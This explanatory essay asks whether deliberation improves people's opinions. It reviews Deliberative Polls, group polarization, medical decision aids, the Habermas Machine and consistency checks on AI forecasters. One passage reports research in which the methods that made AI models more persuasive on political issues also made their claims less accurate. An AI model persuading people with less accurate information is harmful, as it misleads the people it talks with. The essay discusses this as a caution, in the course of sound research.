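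When averaged over whole subjects, the scores tracked accuracy much better, but only in some fields. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 across science and technical subjects generally. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' background beliefs differ more outside the sciences. An organiser who wanted to use the method on arguments about access and wilderness would have little reason to trust the scores. The choice of expert also matters, and Qiu and colleagues recommend making it by trying several on questions with known answers. The organiser would again have to assume that what works on those questions also works on the ones nobody can check.

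## Is a change of mind after informed discussion an improvement?

Peer prediction works best with the opinions people hold before they talk, but supporters of deliberation care more about what people think afterwards. If the residents on the forest panel study the issue, hear both sides and change their minds, it is natural to assume their new opinions are better than their old ones. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed Deliberative Polling to find out what a whole public would think if it had studied and discussed an issue in this way. Researchers have run dozens of these polls since 1994.

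### How a Deliberative Poll works

To hold one on the forest road, the city would go through these steps:

1. The organiser draws a random sample of residents, ideally several hundred, and surveys them before they see any material.
2. A committee whose members disagree about the road checks a briefing for balance and accuracy, and everyone in the sample receives it.
3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, in randomly assigned groups of about a dozen. Moderators take each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views.
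4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to experts who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the original questions again in confidence. Nobody votes, and the groups don't have to reach a common view.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and no discussion.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the second survey is meant to show what the public would think under good conditions. This is a counterfactual claim, because most residents will never spend a weekend this way. It holds only if the people who came resemble those who did not, the weekend caused the change, and the conditions were good. Survey data can help test the first two assumptions. The third is partly a judgment about how people ought to form opinions, and someone who thinks the experts were badly chosen will reject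 it regardless of the data. Two equally fair weekends with different experts might also lead the public to different conclusions.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) use a more demanding counterfactual. They ask whether deliberation moves people towards the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so we can't tell from the size of a change whether it brought people closer to them.

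### What changed in America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll in Dallas, while 844 other voters served as controls. The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. The average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them. By the researchers' count, 20 of the changes were statistically significant compared with the control group.

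Some shifts were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government savings fund for every newborn, fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly than before, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

People's willingness to depart from their party's line is encouraging, but Myers and Mendelberg (2013) caution in *Political Deliberation*, a review of the research, that a change of opinion alone is little evidence of improvement. Manipulation and prejudice also change minds, and people can learn a great deal and still find that their original opinion was right. Some Democrats in Dallas, for example, worried about the cost of ambitious proposals. Their new view of baby bonds was probably better informed if they had previously overlooked real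 costs, but not if somebody had exaggerated the costs, and the survey answers would look the same either way.

Gains in knowledge are easier to defend as improvements, and most studies that test for them find them. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that participants in a Danish poll on whether to adopt the euro still had their new knowledge three months later. It is less clear that learning causes the changes of opinion. Fishkin found that opinions changed most among people who knew the most at the end of a poll, but found no link between opinion change and gains in knowledge scores. Fishkin and others argue that final scores measure learning better than gains do. Myers and Mendelberg point out that if gains are the better measure, learning did not produce the changes.

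### Did the changes last?

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants again. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Policy area | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
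| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, two-thirds of the overall shift had disappeared, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for public consultation, because policymakers should want the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer if the participants forgot the arguments. But if they changed their minds partly because they liked the people in their group, their later opinions may be the more considered ones. An organiser could test whether forgetting was the cause by sending half of the participants a reminder of the arguments before the final survey. If it was, the reminder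 should bring back some of the change in opinion.

Differences in voting lasted longer. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among the participants and by 4 among the controls. The participants were also following the campaign more closely than the controls. Ten months after the weekend in Dallas, more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress, although their scores on this had not risen during the weekend itself.

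Some of the gap in voting probably existed from the start. Before the weekend, the participants were about a third of a point more liberal than the controls on the ten-point scale and had more education. Fishkin and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such differences, and participants near the middle of the scale still favoured Biden more than the model predicted. A vote for one candidate is not evidence of better judgment, though the weekend may well have made people more engaged with politics.

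### Who changed places with whom

Averages don't show how each person's view changed during a discussion. Suppose three residents rate their support for the road closure 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion. Afterwards, their ratings might be 4, 5 and 6, which keeps them in the same order, or 6, 5 and 4, which makes the strongest supporter the most doubtful. The average and the spread are the same in both cases, but in the first the residents may only have moved towards the middle.

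Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure the difference with a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. They compare every pair of participants on a question, before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

If everyone keeps their place, τ is 1. If half of the pairs swap order, τ is 0. Many people give identical ratings, so the researchers break ties by adding a small random number to each person's ratings, using the same number before and after.

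They applied this to two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants from four countries. The rank correlation was lower among people who deliberated than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

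The effect was consistent but small. In the first poll, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so about 38 per cent of pairs were reversed among those who deliberated and 35 per cent among those who only answered the survey twice. In the second poll, the figures were 34 and 31 per cent, so most of the reshuffling in both polls happened without any deliberation.

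Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects reconsideration rather than drift towards the middle, but confusion or social pressure could also cause it. People left confused by the discussion would answer more erratically and so swap places more often. Social pressure could have a similar effect because the first poll took place in 2,069 small-group meetings. If each group had adopted the view of its most fluent speaker, some groups would have moved up the scale and others down, changing the overall ranking of the 6,342 participants even though every group had conformed.

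Effects on polarization, measured by the variance of opinions, differed from issue to issue. In the first poll, variance rose on 28 questions and fell on 43. In the second, it rose on only four of 44. The typical question's variance in the first poll fell by 4 per cent among participants but by 6.8 per cent among the controls, so the fall among participants is not evidence that discussion reduced polarization.

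At a third event, in 2021, with students from 38 American colleges and universities, the researchers compared changes of opinion with what people had said. Language models rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported a proposal, how well the speaker justified them and how new they were. Groups that heard more supportive statements moved further towards support, and the link was stronger where the statements were better justified. Novelty made no detectable difference. The pattern also held among people who had said nothing on the topic, so it does not come only from speakers announcing opinions they had already changed.

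This is roughly what supporters of deliberation would hope for, but "justified" has a narrow meaning here. The models rated whether a statement included examples or anecdotes that supported the speaker's point, so a vivid false story could score highly. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with human raters on a related set of ratings. The model came closer to the human average than a single rater did, though pairs of raters did better on justification. That supports the ratings' reliability, but neither the model nor the raters checked whether the statements were true. The event also had no control group, and the briefing may have persuaded people who then spoke up for the proposals without influencing anyone else.

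### Group polarization

After discussion, groups tend to move further in the direction they already lean, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this often makes opinions more extreme without making them wiser. One reason for the shift is that members mostly hear arguments for the side the group already favours. Another is that they compare themselves with each other and adjust their views to fit in.

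In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In groups of about six, each drawn from a single city, they discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their private answers afterwards. Members of the same group also disagreed less than before. In an earlier study of mock juries by Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman, 27 per cent of juries that awarded punitive damages chose a sum at least as high as the highest any member had favoured before the discussion.

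A participant from Boulder could truthfully have reported hearing new arguments and reconsidering, but the same kind of discussion in Colorado Springs would probably have moved that person the other way.

Fishkin replies that Deliberative Polls remove the causes of this effect. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing and the moderators raise arguments a group might not think of, and the confidential survey reduces the pressure to conform. The evidence mostly supports this. Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 Deliberative Polls and found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform, or to move towards the views of socially advantaged members. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used the random make-up of discussion tables at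 a large American event on fiscal policy, and their results also went against Sunstein's prediction.

The part of the design that prevents polarization is harder to identify. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested this in Finland by grouping people with similar views on immigration and giving them a briefing, a moderator and rules for discussion. The groups did not polarize as Sunstein's account predicts, which suggests that structure can help prevent polarization even when everyone leans the same way.

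All these studies compare small groups with each other, so they could miss a shift that every group at an event shares. The Dallas figures are consistent with such a shift. In all five policy areas, the participants' average began on the liberal side of the midpoint, and in four of them it moved further in that direction, as Sunstein would expect of one large group. On the economy, however, it moved half a point back towards the middle. Perhaps the better arguments were on the liberal side in four areas and on the conservative side in the fifth. The parties also moved closer together, but they could have done so even if the participants as a whole moved the wrong way.

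### Does the briefing do the work?

The control groups in these polls got no briefing, so the briefing alone might explain the changes. If reading it at home would have had the same effect, the city wouldn't need to pay for the weekend.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, separated the effect of discussion from that of reading a briefing in a poll around New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants all received the same briefing on whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and everyone answered a survey after the first session. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that, at that point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed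 their opinions of it dramatically, while those who had only read about it had not. The effect on opinions about the airport was much weaker. Most people had probably heard the arguments about the airport already, since the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test in Tanzania, on how the country should manage newly discovered natural gas. Some people only watched an information video, while others also spent two days in discussions and question sessions with experts. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions measurably. They became more favourable to independent oversight of the gas revenue and much less favourable to handing it out as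 cash. *Does talking matter?*, an Irish study of a citizens' assembly, also included a group that received the information without the discussion, and it too found that deliberation had a separate effect.

These experiments show that meeting in person has an effect that a briefing does not. They don't quite isolate the effect of conversation, because people in the New Haven and Tanzanian sessions could also question experts. The Tanzanian result also doesn't fit well with the view that deliberation improves opinions by informing people. If the video taught people as much as the full event did, the knowledge the researchers tested cannot explain why only one group changed its mind. Perhaps discussion helped people see what the facts implied for policy, but social influence could also explain the difference.

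Sandefur and colleagues tested whether participants were influenced by others in their group. They randomly assigned participants and facilitators to groups of about 15, so the initial majority opinion varied between groups. Participants did not move towards their group's initial majority, or towards the views of its men, its wealthier members or its facilitator. This makes the simplest kinds of conformity less likely, but it doesn't rule out influence from the experts, because every group heard them.

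### Asking the participants

If outsiders cannot agree on whether the new opinions are better, perhaps the people who changed their minds should decide. They have held both opinions and can compare them, and on questions of value it is hard to name anyone better placed to judge.

Most organisers ask participants for this verdict at the end of the event, when it is least informative. In Dallas, the median answers to the evaluation questions were close to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Fishkin and colleagues left the ratings out of their analysis because they varied too little. When nearly everyone gives full marks, the ratings can't distinguish an excellent procedure from an adequate one. Participants can also judge some things better than others. For example, they know whether anyone interrupted them, but not whether the discussion left out an important fact.

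A later verdict may be more useful, because by then people have lived with the decision. Medicine has the most experience with such verdicts. A man with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery and regular monitoring. One patient may dread leaving a cancer in place, while another may care more about avoiding incontinence, so no single choice is right for both. Clinics therefore use leaflets, videos or interactive tools, called decision aids, that explain the options and their likely effects and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers test the aids by asking how much patients know, whether their choices fit their stated values, and whether they later regret their choices.

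The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used them were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks and probably about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, but the two groups did not differ in regret.

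Patients who use the aids don't regret fewer of their choices, but the aids could still lead to better ones, because regret depends heavily on luck. A patient who chose surgery for good reasons may regret it after a rare complication, while one who chose carelessly and recovered well has nothing to regret. Patients also never experience the option they turned down, and many come to terms with whatever they chose. Regret about the forest road would be an unreliable measure for the same reasons.

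The fit between values and choices is a better test because researchers don't have to decide which values are right, but the values must be the patient's own. Suppose an aid describes incontinence so vividly that a patient comes to fear it more than anything else, says so on the questionnaire and chooses monitoring. The choice fits the stated values because the aid has influenced both. Researchers can partly guard against this by recording the patient's values before the aid as well as after it. If the values have changed, researchers still have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

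### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, made participants' approval the aim of the procedure. Their Google DeepMind system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups write a joint statement on a political question. Each member first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

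Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, participants' own views had often moved closer together. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

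The study compared the system with other participants who acted as mediators, and professional mediators might have done better. More importantly, the researchers had trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, so high approval shows that the training worked. That is an achievement if the aim is a statement that a divided group can accept, but high approval is much weaker evidence that the group now judges the issue better. The system doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group overestimate the traffic on the forest road, a statement that repeats the mistake may please them more than one that corrects it.

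Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities would be too small to influence the group statement even when the outcome affected them most. She also noted that members cannot explain their feelings to one another, though doing so can help people understand their opponents.

Later research on AI persuasion gives another reason to be cautious about approval. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models' task was to persuade people, whereas the Habermas Machine's is to find common ground. But the study shows that a system can become better at changing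 minds while giving people less accurate information.

### What endorsement can show

Approval has some value as evidence. If most of the forest panel said a month later that they had felt bullied into supporting closure, the city would have good reason to distrust the result. When the question is about values, it is hard to call a change an improvement if people reject it on reflection.

The city learns much less from the residents' approval, because a misleading process can earn it too. Suppose a witness wrongly tells the panel that the road's traffic has killed half of the forest's owls. The residents believe the claim, so they support closure and are sincerely grateful for a discussion that they think taught them something important.

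How much the city learns from participants' approval depends on how often bad procedures also receive it. Suppose 95 per cent of sound procedures and 90 per cent of persuasive but misleading ones win approval. If the city initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely, approval raises the probability that its procedure was sound from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

The city could make the test harder to pass. A month after the discussion, it could show the panellists the strongest objections to what they had heard, along with any errors that independent checkers had found, and ask whether they still stood by their change of mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of sound procedures would pass this test and only 40 per cent of misleading ones would. Passing would then raise the probability that the procedure was sound from 50 to 69 per cent. People's endorsement of their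 change of mind is stronger evidence when they know what might have misled them. The owl story would fail this test only if a checker had found that it was false.

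## Does more consistent reasoning mean better judgment?

An observer can find some mistakes without outside information, because the forest panel's judgments sometimes contradict one another. If the panel estimates that 500 vehicles use the road each day and 9,000 use it each month, at least one figure is wrong. But estimates of 500 a day and 15,000 a month are consistent, and both could still be far too high.

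Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this principle to test AI systems whose answers people cannot judge directly. One was the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling makes no difference to who should win, but it sometimes changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 per cent. Even a beginner could see that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong, though not which one. Such large contradictions appeared on fewer than one in a thousand of the 200,000 boards tested, so they were isolated errors by a strong engine.

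### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Suppose the panel gives a 60 per cent chance that the number of nests will rise next year and, elsewhere in the questionnaire, a 60 per cent chance that it won't. The two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the panel has overstated at least one by 10 points or more. If the panel were willing to bet at these probabilities, a gambler could sell it two tickets for 60p each, one that pays £1 if the number rises and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. The panel would pay £1.20 and collect £1 whatever happened.

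Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability if, and only if, nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends this as a test of AI models because it needs no answer key and covers everything those rules require. But Andrews warns that a model can pass and still have terrible beliefs.

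Passing the test guarantees little about accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. The panel's two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26, whether or not the nests increase. Changing both to 50 per cent would bring the average down to 0.25 in either case, even if the panel had learned nothing about birds. Forecasts of 90 per cent for a rise and 10 per cent against are also consistent, as are 10 and 90. If the nests do increase, the first pair averages 0.01 and the second 0.81.

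Linked questions let an observer find less obvious contradictions. The panel can't reasonably think that 80 or more nests are more likely than 50 or more. The chance that the city closes the road, multiplied by the chance that nests increase if it does, must equal the chance that both happen. An observer can run all of these checks before next spring's count.

### How closely consistency has tracked accuracy

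In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They took questions with known outcomes from forecasting websites and news articles, and generated related questions whose answers were linked by ten logical rules. They put each question separately to forecasters built on eight language models. For each rule, they measured how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts, and compared this with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy.

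| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The rule about conditional chances was the best guide to accuracy, possibly because it is hard to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything satisfies the rule about A and not A, but breaks the conditional rule, because the chance of both events should then be 25 per cent. The simpler rule was a poor guide, and on news questions the forecasters who broke it more were, if anything, more accurate. Paleka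 and colleagues add that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Later work on newer models found a closer match. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's return on the next trading day. Each model gave probabilities for 14 linked events, one per conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They measured inconsistency as the gambler's guaranteed profit per pound staked. This equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, where the size of a change is the most that any single probability moves. For the panel's two forecasts of 60 per cent, it is 10 percentage points. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong by at least that much, so inconsistency, like disagreement between panels, sets a minimum on the error.

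The most consistent model was inconsistent by an average of 0.2 points, and the least consistent by 20. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in consistency accompanied a difference of only about 10% in accuracy. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

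Andrews and Sarkar also asked the most consistent model about returns two, five and ten years ahead. Its inconsistency was between 0.7 and 0.8 points at all three horizons. This sets only a small minimum for its error, which could be much larger. The correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from next-day forecasts, so anyone who relies on it at ten years needs to argue that it transfers, as with results from any other checkable question.

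Consistency also depends on how the organiser asks the questions. When the same model saw all 14 events in one query, its inconsistency almost vanished. A panel that answers linked questions side by side can likewise make its numbers add up without thinking more carefully about birds. The organiser will learn more by asking the questions on different days or mixing them with unrelated ones.

### Does removing contradictions help?

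Even a close correlation between consistency and accuracy would not show that making forecasters more consistent makes them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably on other rules, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election example to show that making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45 per cent. If the true chances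 are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, but that doesn't help someone who needed only the first forecast.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of improving forecasts from a system built on GPT-5.1. One rule they checked was that a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one.

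| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −83% |

A lower Brier score is better, so the two methods that left some violations in place helped accuracy more than the two that removed every violation, one of which made accuracy worse. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from their trained model, its gain fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. A contradiction seems most useful as a reason to look at the evidence again. If the forest panel's forecasts conflict, the organiser should ask the panellists what each forecast is based on before anyone changes a number.

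Improving accuracy may be a better way to improve consistency than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained on the outcomes of past events. After training, its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15 per cent overall, although it got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

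### Consistent and wrong

Researchers often use a simpler test, asking the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer changes. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how well four AI models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, was the least accurate, giving the right direction in only 43 per cent of trials, but it would have passed a screen for consistency alone because it was consistent in 96 per cent.

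Consistent answers are still a good sign on easy questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), AI agents were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on tasks they approached in much the same way each time, and 41 to 65 per cent of the time on tasks where their approach varied a lot. Much of that gap came from differences in how difficult the tasks were. Consistency gave no warning of error on the hard tasks, where an organiser most needs one. The scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases there as wrong.

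Some forecasters are consistent because they apply one crude rule to everything. That may be why *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency among smaller models when researchers reworded the questions. A more capable model can be consistently wrong too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how models apply a concept when writing an answer and when assessing one. The most consistent models also reproduced more known types of clinical mistake, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores.

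Easy consistency checks also become less informative as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did extremely well on two basic checks, so passing them no longer helps identify the better forecasters.

### When a group contradicts itself

Preferences can conflict, just as probabilities can. Suppose three residents rank three options for the forest road: closing it, keeping it as a dirt track, or paving it.

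| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Close | Track | Pave |
| Sam | Track | Pave | Close |
| Tess | Pave | Close | Track |

Each ranking makes sense, but the group's majority preferences go round in a circle. Ruth and Tess prefer closing the road to keeping the track, Ruth and Sam prefer keeping the track to paving, and Sam and Tess prefer paving to closing. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option the chair saves for last will win, so the result reflects the order of voting rather than what the residents want.

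This cannot happen if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in one order along a line, such as close, track, pave, so that every voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Ruth and Sam fit that order, but Tess doesn't, because she ranks the middle option, the track, last. If she ranked it second, it would beat both alternatives by two votes to one. When preferences are single-peaked, the winner is always the favourite of the middle voter on the line.

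*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) examined whether deliberation brings groups closer to this condition, using data on 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls. It measured the largest share of a group whose rankings fit a single line. For Ruth, Sam and Tess, that share is two-thirds.

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should generate its electricity, but did not rise on well-known ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. Among people who knew more by the end, it rose by an average of 15 points, compared with 5 for the rest. This difference suggests that participants were not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

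Participants' agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues think discussion helps people see what they are disagreeing about. In a debate about energy, for example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is somewhere in between, and then rank the three by how much they care about cost and pollution.

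A group that shares such a line can reach a stable majority decision. That is a benefit, but it is less clear that the group's judgment has improved. Tess may rank the dirt track last because its loose soil washes onto the reef, which either paving or closing the road would stop. If discussion persuades her to think only about how much access the villagers get, her ranking will fit the line, but the panel will overlook the erosion.

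### The Deliberative Reason Index

The real jury on which the forest panel is modelled met in Far North Queensland to consider the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. It is also the most striking case in Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues' *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), which introduces a measure of how well a group's preferences fit its reasons. The idea is that two people who see an issue in much the same way should want much the same thing done, and people who see it differently should differ about as much over what to do. Researchers calculate the Deliberative Reason Index as follows:

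1. Each participant privately sorts 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". In Queensland, one said that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and another that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas.
2. Each participant ranks the options. The jury had five, from laying bitumen to closing the road and restoring the land.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements and another between their rankings of the options.
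4. They plot the two correlations as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The distance is the difference between the correlations divided by √2.
5. They average the distances for each person and then combine the results for the group, on a scale where higher is better. Most groups score between 0 and 1, and random answers would score about 0.

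Suppose two jurors' responses to the statements have a correlation of 0.6, but their rankings of the options have a correlation of −0.2. They largely share the same concerns but prefer different options. Their distance from the line is 0.8/√2, or 0.57. If both correlations were −0.2, the distance would be zero, because the jurors would disagree about the options exactly as much as about the statements. Agreement alone therefore doesn't raise the index.

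The 12 Queensland jurors make 66 possible pairs. Before they deliberated, most pairs agreed more about the considerations than about the options, and the index was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame campaigners on both sides, whose misleading claims had divided people who shared many concerns. After four days of deliberation, the index was 0.49.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. Two of the studies had control groups that only answered the surveys, which makes it less likely that the rise came from answering the same questions twice. In Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while the control group's fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In an Australian jury on genome editing, it rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the control group's rose from 0.43 to 0.45. As with Deliberative Polls, these comparisons cannot separate the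 effect of discussion from that of the information participants received. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 people who took part in the forums, and those who completed the surveys may have been more engaged than the rest.

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums on climate policy, for a total of 22 forums and 427 people. The index rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, which is a large increase. It rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one, and the changes in the other seven could have been chance.

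The results varied with the design. Gains were strong, for example, in a long event for ordinary citizens that began with group-building activities, ended without a vote and had little direct influence on policy. Gains were weak or absent where people with a personal stake in the issue had a direct influence on the decision. They were also weak in a short event that did little to build the group and ended in a vote. Veri and Niemeyer suspect that such conditions encourage people to defend positions rather than weigh reasons. But there were too few forums to separate these influences properly. None, for example, combined a vote with strong group-building.

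### Could the index rise for the wrong reasons?

If all 12 panellists adopted one fluent speaker's reasons and ranking, every correlation would be 1, every pair would sit on the line, and the index would reach its maximum. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that conformity on both reasons and preferences would raise the index, but reply that people answer the surveys in private and so gain nothing by pretending to agree. Conformity on preferences alone would lower the index, because people's rankings would converge while their reasons did not. In the forums whose plots Niemeyer and colleagues examined, pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and options had also moved closer to the line, which would not happen if everyone had copied one person.

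The last reply is the strongest, but it doesn't rule out panellists copying two leaders. Suppose the panel splits into two camps of six, and each member adopts their leader's reasons and ranking. The 30 pairs within the camps agree on everything. If the two leaders' reasons and rankings both have a correlation of −0.5, the 36 pairs across the camps also lie exactly on the line. The index would be perfect, although ten of the 12 panellists had stopped thinking for themselves. Private surveys wouldn't reveal this, because people can sincerely believe what a persuasive speaker has told them.

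The index can also rise when people leave. In one of the climate forums, the firmest sceptics walked out once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index then rose. Niemeyer and colleagues regard the sceptics' behaviour as strategic, and it may have been, but a measure of how well a group reasons together should not improve merely because dissenters leave.

The result also depends on which statements are in the survey. The researchers draw them from public debate on the issue but still decide which to include, and a correlation weights them all equally. Suppose two panellists agree about erosion, tourism and the reef, but one also believes that nobody should ever build in a World Heritage area. That conviction is a good reason for them to want opposite things, yet the index would count their disagreement as poor reasoning. If the survey left that statement out, their disagreement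 would look even less reasonable. Using the same survey before and after deliberation, and with a control group, makes changes easier to interpret, but it can't show that the list of statements was fair or complete.

Finally, the index doesn't measure whether people's reasons are true. If every panellist believes the false owl story and moves closure up their ranking accordingly, their reasons and preferences will fit together as well as if the story were true. Niemeyer and colleagues leave truth out intentionally, because they want a measure that doesn't require anyone to decide what the right outcome is. They think experts are unlikely to impose one view of an issue on a group that hears from several sides, and their data show no sign that this happened. But the owl story could have this effect without dominating the whole debate.

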